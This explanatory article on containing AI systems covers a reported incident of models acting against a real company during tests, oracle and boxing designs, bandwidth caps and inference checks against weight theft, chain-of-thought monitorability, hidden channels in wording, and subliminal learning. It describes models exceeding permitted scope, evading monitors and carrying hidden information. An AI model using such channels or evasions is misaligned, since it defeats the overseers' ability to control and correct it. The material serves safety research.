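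The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator told the model this. The research model stopped on its own, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic had at first taken the stop as an encouraging sign.

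Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they did. It was assessing its own models, but has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. The replays also have limits, because a model given an edited transcript to continue may be continuing behaviour already in it.

A false statement about the internet can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because Mythos 5 also took them in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's tests, where internet access was deliberate (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would have worked without anyone having to determine what the models believed.

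### Checking the seal

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the service that runs the model, since the model usually runs outside the test environment. Blocking by default partly avoids Lampson's problem, because engineers list the connections they want to allow and don't have to think of every other possible connection. It does not close channels that run through the permitted connection or through a shared machine.

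Testers should also have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. This lets them use the model's skill to find channels before the real test begins. But if the model reports nothing, the testers know only that it found no way out or did not tell them about one. Anthropic therefore also asks for monitoring during the test, with a person alerted and the run ended if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

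## Narrow channels and limits on the amount of information

Developers who cannot be sure of finding every channel can still limit how much information the known ones carry. One long-standing proposal is the oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed oracles as a way to use an AI that might be far more intelligent than people and have flawed goals. They found that even a system this restricted would be hard to control.

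A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, says oracles are attractive because people with opposed values could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, even though they would disagree about what a safe autonomous AI should do. But the oracle's answers may persuade someone to let it out. The paper cites informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and talked three of five people into releasing him, although each stood to receive $10 for refusing. Five conversations between humans are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that text alone can be enough to persuade someone to release it.

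The companion paper therefore suggests allowing only three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whereas a probability given to three digits carries about 10. Narrow answers slow manipulation down, but every further question gives the oracle another opportunity to manipulate. Twenty questions with three possible answers each allow about 3.5 billion different sequences, or about 32 bits. The paper also recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans, and checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them. According to the paper, limiting what people tell the oracle would probably help less, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions.

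Limiting an oracle's communication does not change what it is trying to achieve. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early essay, objects that a powerful system without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". For example, a system that aims to make accurate forecasts could make the world easier to forecast.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and at least one message would get people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that could send any message would send one that gets it released.

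A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list, L, of answers known or strongly suspected to be safe. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, but that length would be difficult to estimate. In the Hugging Face incident, the two letters "GO" were enough to set off an unauthorised action.

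A fixed list of answers has an advantage over a limit on length, because people can decide beforehand how they would respond to each answer. If an investor asks an oracle to name one of 32 companies, the investor can prepare a plan for each company and withdraw the question if any plan is unacceptable. If the investor does ask the question, the oracle chooses among plans that the investor wrote.

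Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar example to explain the reward. The question is which company's shares will perform best over the next week. If the oracle's answer is o, and the company it names comes r(o)th out of |L| companies, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

With 32 companies, naming the best performer earns a reward of 1, naming the second best earns 30/31, and naming the worst earns 0. The investor acts on the answer, waits a week, and then gives the reward, which ends the episode.

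The reward has to be episodic, meaning the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. An oracle that optimized for later rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Using several oracles can bring the same problem back. Suppose developers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they need 10 bits to learn which of 1,024 files contains a bug. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 possible messages, all of them safe, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. One pair might form a message that persuades the reader to release both oracles.

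The developers can avoid this if they can verify the first half of the answer by itself. The first five bits narrow the search to 32 files, so they could search those files, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from the content of the combined message. If the developers can check only the complete answer, both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when someone reads it, and each has a reason to supply its half of the dangerous message.

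An answer from a permitted list can also cause the result it predicts. If an oracle names the bank most likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no answer that anyone can simply measure afterwards. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. People can judge the difference by opinion alone. This allows the oracle to be asked more kinds of questions, but it also gives it a reason to choose projects that will impress the judges.

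### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, which is meant to remove the oracle's reason for manipulating people. This design puts no limit on the length of an answer.

With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. This is the erasure event, E. When it happens, an automatic system records the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. When it does not happen, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

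R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's forecast of it. I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a way of scoring forecasts that gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Its expected value is

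−Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

where E[F] is the expected value of F and Var(F) measures how much F varies. If the forecast cannot affect F, the forecaster can change only the second part, which is highest when o = E[F].

Writing P(E) for the probability of erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) · 0

An answer can manipulate people only if someone reads it, and every case where someone does falls in the second term, where the reward is zero whatever happens next. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers or escaping. In the first term nobody sees the forecast, so it cannot change F, and the oracle does best by giving E[F | E], the value it would expect if nobody saw its answer. P(E) can be small without changing which answer is best, because it multiplies every score by the same amount.

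To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine companies whose profits depend partly on published forecasts. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If the oracle's forecast p becomes public, the profit will instead be

0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · p

The counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6. If people read this forecast, investors and customers react, and the profit comes to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low.

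An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the forecasts people read would look for a forecast that makes itself true. That means solving p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. This forecast would be exactly right, but only because publishing it raised the profit by 4.5. A higher profit may be welcome, but the same incentive could favour forecasting a bankruptcy if the forecast would cause one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment with 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a public forecast ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to forecast the profits, using only the erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on published forecasts, where the profit formula implies that even a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19. The experiment shows that training only on erased episodes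 produces the intended forecasts, but not whether the same training would leave a capable model with no motive to manipulate, because this network couldn't plan or persuade.

### Objections to the counterfactual design

The design works only for questions that the automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, even though nobody has seen that answer. Learning is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle has to answer 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000.

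Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring system. This moves part of the security problem from the human reader to an automated scorer, and nobody can check the hidden answers for signs of an attack because the design requires that they stay unread. An oracle has much more opportunity to manipulate a scorer that judges the quality of a long text than one that only compares two numbers.

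Long answers can also be harmful even if the oracle has no motive to cause harm. For example, if people ask it to predict a document from next year that a misaligned AI would write, an accurate prediction would deliver that AI's message to them.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that people would use the design as intended. Someone who needs an answer and does not get it will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. The system then scores the first, hidden answer in a world where people have read a forecast on the same subject. Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw this and ruled out asking a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. Users who follow that rule must sometimes go without an answer, even to the questions that matter most to them.

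One organisation's rule also does not bind another. Rubi and Johannes consider two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle makes its forecast on the assumption that people will see the other oracle's forecast but not its own. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, each oracle would then forecast 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. This is only possible if both forecast 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to prevent.

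A possible remedy is to have each oracle forecast a world in which oracles cannot exist. Rubi and Johannes do not know how to train a model to do this, since there is no such world to score its forecasts against. The forecasts would also be less useful to people living in a world with advanced AI.

Their most general objection is that the formula for R describes what the developers reward, but training may give the model a different aim. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs need an oracle that cares about only one episode. Rubi and Johannes think many training procedures might produce such an oracle by default, but they are unsure and know of no way to make it more likely. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution, because some of the agents were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own episode would not have done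 that.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to prove that a boxed agent would have no use for power in the outside world. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), can hold a multi-step conversation and is not limited to choosing answers from a list. Its safety depends on when the agent's words can affect the outside world.

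The agent runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent receives zero reward for the remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens. The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's rewards are final, so any power the agent gained outside would come too late to increase them.

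A second person, the mentor, chooses the agent's actions in some episodes. The agent asks the mentor to do this less often as it has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent's initial set of hypotheses includes a true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. To satisfy this assumption, the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives, so nobody could run the algorithm in practice.

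The argument about timing has a gap. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and the agent might come to believe that the stored number is what counts. Something outside the room could alter that number after the episode, so the agent would then have a reason to influence what the operator did after leaving.

To close this gap, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour hypotheses about the world that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that uses ℓ memory cells receives an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. The second formal assumption is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than the true description. The idea is that modelling both the room and the outside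 world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

If both assumptions hold, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The result does not establish how the agent behaves before then. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they call this argument informal. Their evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. On a public leaderboard of learning programs, those that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments.

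Cohen and colleagues discuss two ways the agent might still misbehave. It could threaten the operator with harm outside the room to get a high reward, but they reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving. The agent could also offer a convincing but wrong solution, since it earns its reward by satisfying the operator. They do not consider this dangerous, because a better-informed team could find the fault and try again. That reply is weaker when people act on the solution before they find the fault, for example by building a bridge or making a drug from a flawed design.

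### Caps on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data limits its volume, whatever its content, which makes it useful against attempts by a model or a thief to copy the weights. Transfer time is file size divided by transfer rate, so even a crude cap can make a large file take years to copy out.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of a large model | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
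| The weights of Qwen3.5-122B | 122 gigabytes | 34 hours | 141 days |
| A 200-word message | About 1,200 bytes | About a thousandth of a second | About an eighth of a second |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | Far less than a thousandth of a second | About three thousandths of a second |

Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". They restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model weights, and security software can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before staff noticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the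 weights on networks with no outside connection.

Setting up a cap is also a way to search for channels. Anthropic reported that the work had the further benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

The controls were part of a security standard aimed at human attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It did not cover governments that specifically target the company, insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, or the few other groups able to devise new attacks using unknown software flaws. OpenAI's models exploited unknown flaws in July 2026, so a capable misaligned model may be more like the attackers the standard excluded than those it covered.

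A company that sells access to its model has to let the answers out, so it can't cap that channel as tightly as its other connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of a provider's data centres. A cap of 10 kilobytes per second would allow only 864 megabytes a day, or about 430,000 answers of 2,000 bytes each. If a provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, two days of answers are as large as the weights of a 2-terabyte model.

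### Checking the answers a model serves

Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Their defence relies on a second computer, which can work out what the answer should have been.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, text and seed should produce the same token. In the proposed system, a secure log records each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of the calculations and looks for tokens that differ from those in the log. Checking an answer is faster than producing it because the server can check all the tokens in parallel.

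Answers without hidden data also vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions can change with how busy the server is. This occasionally changes which token the model chooses. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed has to hide data within this variation. For one model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their check leaves the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

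They argue that a leak this slow might not be worth the effort, because the stolen model could be out of date before the thief had all of it. This is a good argument about a thief who wants to make money, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned model, because an outdated copy could still act on its own.

The guarantee also requires that the log and the checking server be trustworthy, that the attacker be unable to predict which answers the server will check, and that there be no other way to send information out, such as through the timing of replies. The method detects a server that departs from the model's normal output, but it does not protect against a model whose normal output reveals its weights, because the trusted copy would produce the same text.

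Turning the check into a practical alarm proved difficult. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how often the output of four models differed on replay when there was no attack. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one such token. The paper also tested an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous. The alarm missed every attack by an attacker without the seed and went off on every attack-free sequence of answers in the same test. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time.

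Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score. It starts at 1, rises when an answer contains differences that are hard to explain by rounding, and falls otherwise. An alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. If traffic stays similar to the honest answers used to set up the test, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This method caught every simulated attack by an attacker without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

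Attackers who knew the seed did better. On one model, the method detected none of them within 250 answers, even when they were sending about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, and with roughly four bytes of text per token, stealing the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take nearly six years if the model produced 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, and the monitor might well detect the theft in that time. But at about 280 tokens per answer, 250 answers could carry some 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit this channel but cannot remove it or prevent the theft of small secrets.

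### Why one sentence gets through

A cap works against copying because a partial copy of the weights is of little use, so copying does harm only after a very large transfer. Persuasion doesn't need a large transfer. The experiments on political opinion found that a single 200-word message can shift someone's view. A cap strict enough to delay such a message by a day would delay the transfer of a 2-terabyte model by about 4.6 million years, but it would also delay every useful answer of the same length.

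Replaying the answer on a trusted server does not help either. If the model itself wrote the persuasive sentence, the server will produce the same sentence, which shows only that nobody tampered with it.

A short list of permitted answers rules out a persuasive argument because the list doesn't contain one, which has little to do with the number of bits. A one-bit "yes" that approves a faulty release does far more harm than naming one of 1,024 files, which takes ten bits. People who use a narrow channel therefore have to examine what they will do with each answer, or ask for answers they can check before acting, such as a mathematical proof that a machine can verify.

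## What an interpretable channel would have to guarantee

Most useful work needs a wider channel than a short list of permitted answers. A coding agent that may only answer yes or no can help an engineer locate a rounding error, but it can't write the correction. A 100-line change with 40 characters per line is about 32,000 bits, and nobody can prepare a response to every possible change in advance. A gate on such a channel has to rely on someone understanding what passes through it.

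In an interpretable channel, the reader at the gate can do this reliably. The reader is often not the receiver. When the coding agent asks a second agent to review its change, the reviewing agent is the receiver, and an engineer who checks their messages is the reader. To rely on that check, the engineer would need four guarantees:

- Completeness: nothing that matters goes round the channel.
- Fidelity: the reader takes from the message what the receiver acts on.
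- No surplus: the message carries nothing beyond that reading.
- Stability: the other guarantees survive further training.

### How each guarantee can fail

Suppose the coding agent's messages are clear and honest, but it also leaves notes for the reviewing agent in a shared folder. The channel then fails only on completeness, because the engineer understands every message correctly but does not know what else the reviewing agent has learned. To test for completeness, the engineer can deliver the same recorded message many times while changing something that only the coding agent can see, such as a name in its files. If the reviews change with the name, information is getting through by another path. This test checks a version of the noninterference condition in which the message is the only permitted route. It detects leaks only of facts that the engineer thinks to vary.

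A chain of thought would have to include all the reasoning that mattered to the model's answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a related property, coverage, from 0 to 4. Text that contains everything a person would need to reach the model's answer scores 4, and pure filler scores 0. The model could still have reached its answer through different reasoning from what it wrote down. The researchers reduce this risk by using only tasks they consider too hard to solve without written reasoning.

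Fidelity fails if the two agents, after long training together, both use "routine cleanup" to mean a change that skips the tests. All their communication passes the gate, but the engineer doesn't know that the reviewing agent reads this harmless phrase as an instruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general result about this problem for pairs of networks in which one describes a model's activations in English and the other reconstructs the activations from the description. If the first network swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous" throughout and the second swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as accurate but the description would mislead a person, so accurate reconstruction cannot establish fidelity.

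A test of fidelity has to involve the reader. Denamganaï gives a reader the description, one true account of a conversation, and several fluent false accounts that each get a detail or two wrong. The reader then ranks the accounts. With the description, an AI reader closed only 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking for one model, and about 25% for another. With the conversation itself, it closed at least 92%. A private code did not cause the low scores, so descriptions can fail this test by being vague or wrong. For the two coding agents, the engineer could use each message to predict what the reviewing agent will do and count how often the prediction is right.

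A message can also carry extra information even when everyone directly involved understands it. Suppose the coding agent truthfully reports its repairs, but writes "fixed" if the customer database contains card numbers and "corrected" if it does not. The reviewing agent treats the two words alike, so fidelity holds, but anyone who knows the pattern can later tell from the log whether the database contains card numbers. Developers can look for this by running the agent with different private facts and checking whether a program can guess the fact from the wording of reports that mean the same thing. Checking that messages look as expected is not enough, because Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that messages can match the expected distribution exactly and still carry private information. They also prove that allowing only one standard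 form per meaning limits how much private information messages carry.

A system can pass all these tests and fail them after its next round of training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's reasoning no longer revealed its misbehaviour after the model was trained to satisfy a monitor. In some runs, reasoning became less informative even though the training put no pressure on it. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested, and testing for stability means repeating the other tests after every change to the weights, including on tasks where developers already know that the model misbehaves. But when Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, the reasoning stayed informative even while the model was being trained to satisfy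 the monitor.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Three terms from the literature on chain of thought overlap with these guarantees. A text is legible if a reader can tell what it means, faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the behaviour, and monitorable for a given reader if that reader can use it to tell whether the model is misbehaving. Each property can occur without the other two. In the table below, the coding agent sometimes deletes a failing test, and the engineer wants to know when it does.

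| Chain of thought | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English about a rounding error, which played no part in what the agent did and is the same whether or not it deletes a test | Yes | No | No |
| A private shorthand that records every real step, but looks the same to the engineer and the monitor whatever the agent does | No | Yes | No |
| Meaningless strings that record no real step, but become much longer whenever the agent deletes a test | No | No | Yes |

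A program that only counts characters could catch the deletions in the last row. It would be useful, but nobody could explain why it worked or predict when it would stop working.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires comparing the text with the model's internal computation, which nobody can yet fully interpret. Emmons and colleagues therefore measure legibility and coverage instead. They score the two separately, so a text in an unfamiliar language can have full coverage if a translation contains all the necessary steps. The five models they tested scored above 95% on both measures, but the test did not include models trying to evade a reader.

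### What a reader can learn from a message

Anwar and colleagues give monitorability a mathematical form. Let X be the prompt, M the chain of thought, and Y the behaviour of interest, such as whether the agent deletes a test. The information that M provides about Y beyond the prompt is

I(Y; M | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, M)

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, for someone who knows only the prompt. H(Y | X, M) is the uncertainty that remains once that person has also read the chain of thought. Both quantities condition on the prompt because the prompt alone may already predict the behaviour. For instance, if the engineer sets tests that a program can pass only by cheating, the prompt alone makes cheating likely.

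Suppose the agent deletes a test in half of its runs on a certain task. Someone who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent deleted the test in a given run. Suppose also that the chain of thought mentions the deletion in half of the runs where it happens, and never otherwise. A quarter of all runs then contain a mention, which leaves no uncertainty. In the other three quarters, the chance of a deletion is one in three, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.69 bits, so the chain of thought provides about 0.31 bits of information about the deletion.

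The best possible monitor would be right in 75% of these runs, compared with 50% for a guess from the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that this gain in accuracy can never exceed

√(2 · I(Y; M | X))

with the information in natural units, of which one bit is about 0.69. In the example the limit is 66 percentage points and the actual gain is 25, so the limit is loose. But if the information is zero, so is the gain, however long or plausible the text.

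A chain of thought can also be closely connected to the model's output without helping the monitor. If O is the complete output and Y depends only on the output and the prompt, then

I(O; M | X) = I(Y; M | X) + I(O; M | X, Y)

The last term covers everything the text reveals about the output apart from the behaviour of interest. The agent's notes might make it easy to predict which functions it will rename but contain no clue about the deleted test. So even if a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a task, the reasoning may not reveal misbehaviour.

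These formulas assume a reader who can find every pattern in the text. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them, but a reader who cannot decode them learns almost nothing.

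Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. Applied to a chain of thought, their measure becomes

I_V = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, M)

where each term is the uncertainty left by the best method in V. If the reader already predicts as well as anyone could from the prompt alone, I_V cannot exceed I(Y; M | X), and it is smaller whenever the text contains a pattern that the reader misses. Unlike Shannon's measure, I_V can increase with computation. Decoding a message adds nothing in Shannon's sense, but it makes the contents usable. For the same reason, a limited reader may benefit from text that only spells out what the prompt already implied.

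Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's errors into two kinds. In an information gap, the monitor wrongly predicts what the agent will do after writing a given text. In an elicitation error, the monitor would miss the misbehaviour even with full information about the agent's actions, perhaps because its instructions don't list deleting a test as misbehaviour. They expect elicitation errors to dominate with current models. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor removes the information gap, but the copy's aims are as hard to verify as the agent's.

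### Counting the spare bits

The room for a surplus is easy to calculate. Suppose the coding agent writes a report of 20 sentences, and each sentence has four wordings that mean the same to the engineer. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, versions of the report with the same meaning. The choice among them can carry

log₂ 4²⁰ = 20 × 2 = 40 bits

Seven such reports can hold a 256-bit encryption key. If the sentences could also appear in any order without changing the meaning, their order could carry another 61 bits.

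These figures are upper limits. The reports carry hidden content only if the agent's choice of wording depends on something else, such as what is in the customer database, and random choices add only noise. Limiting the agent to two wordings per sentence would leave 20 bits, and limiting it to one would leave none. The count also depends on who is reading. A manager may see no difference between "the error is fixed" and "the error should be fixed", but an engineer would probably ask whether the agent had run the tests.

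### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model trained on its output, even when nobody has asked the teacher to hide anything. In this effect, called subliminal learning, the teacher's choices among seemingly equivalent outputs carry the trait.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. The researchers give a teacher model a standing instruction such as "You love owls", then show it short lists of numbers and ask it to continue each list with up to ten more, of at most three digits each. They filter out every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction. The researchers train it on the remaining lists and then ask it, in many different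 phrasings, to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. It adds that Cloud and colleagues also used teachers trained to be broadly misaligned, and that their students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

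Lists of numbers can carry much more information than the task requires. Each number can carry almost 10 bits, so a ten-number answer can carry about 100, and the task determines little except the format. Gisler and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which the meaning of the text was fixed. They gave the teacher 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals and told it to rephrase each one faithfully. Another model scored how well each version preserved the meaning, and the researchers kept only versions that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed versions containing words related to the animal.

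Students of a teacher instructed to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a teacher without that instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. Students picked up the preference for dolphins almost as strongly when the sentences insulted dolphins.

Only AI models checked that the rephrased sentences kept their meaning, so subtle differences may remain. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a preference passed through a teacher's answers to ordinary requests even after heavy filtering. Feng and colleagues report that later work found slight traces of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. At least part of the apparent surplus was therefore ordinary meaning that the filter had missed.

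Subliminal learning can pass on skills and a tendency to cheat, as well as favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a player could win only by cheating. Students trained on lists of numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the numbers themselves. The letter-counting student learned only from ordinary text, so its result is better evidence about what a saved log could pass on.

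### The shared base model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. They offered a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change when each weight changes slightly, for whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jd. A student that takes a small step towards imitating those outputs changes its own weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is proportional to

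dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if every input is a request for numbers. A student that starts with different weights has a different J, so the overlap can be negative.

Experiments on small networks fit this account. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students learned to recognise handwritten digits with 55% accuracy from teacher outputs that did not stand for digits, compared with 10% for guessing. On average, the students' training updates aligned only very slightly with updates that would improve digit recognition, but the alignment was positive in 78% of training steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports 75% accuracy for a student that shared the teacher's starting weights and 10%, about chance, for one that did not.

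A teacher model passes a preference to a student much more readily when the two share a base model, but a shared base is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared many small language models that differed in their starting weights, training data or both in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did so, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

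### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why a preference for owls changes which numbers a model generates. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (*It's Owl in the Numbers*, 2025) suggested that a model cannot represent all its tokens independently, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues later found that student models still acquired the preference when trained only on tokens without such a link. They traced most of the effect to the rare points in a list where teacher models with different preferences would generate different numbers.

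In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when engineers add it to the activations. They also found that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing its lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference for cats.

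Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, only partly agree. In the two models they studied, students learned a steering vector when the teacher's preference came from one, but not when it came from an instruction. They argue that the trait is passed on through arbitrary quirks in the weights that teacher and student share. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in the other. It should have weakened the effect if the trait were carried by meaningful associations, such as a link between cats and the number nine.

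Some of the signal may be simpler than any of these accounts suggest. Tang and colleagues generated artificial lists that matched the teacher's answers only in how often each number came first. These lists passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another.

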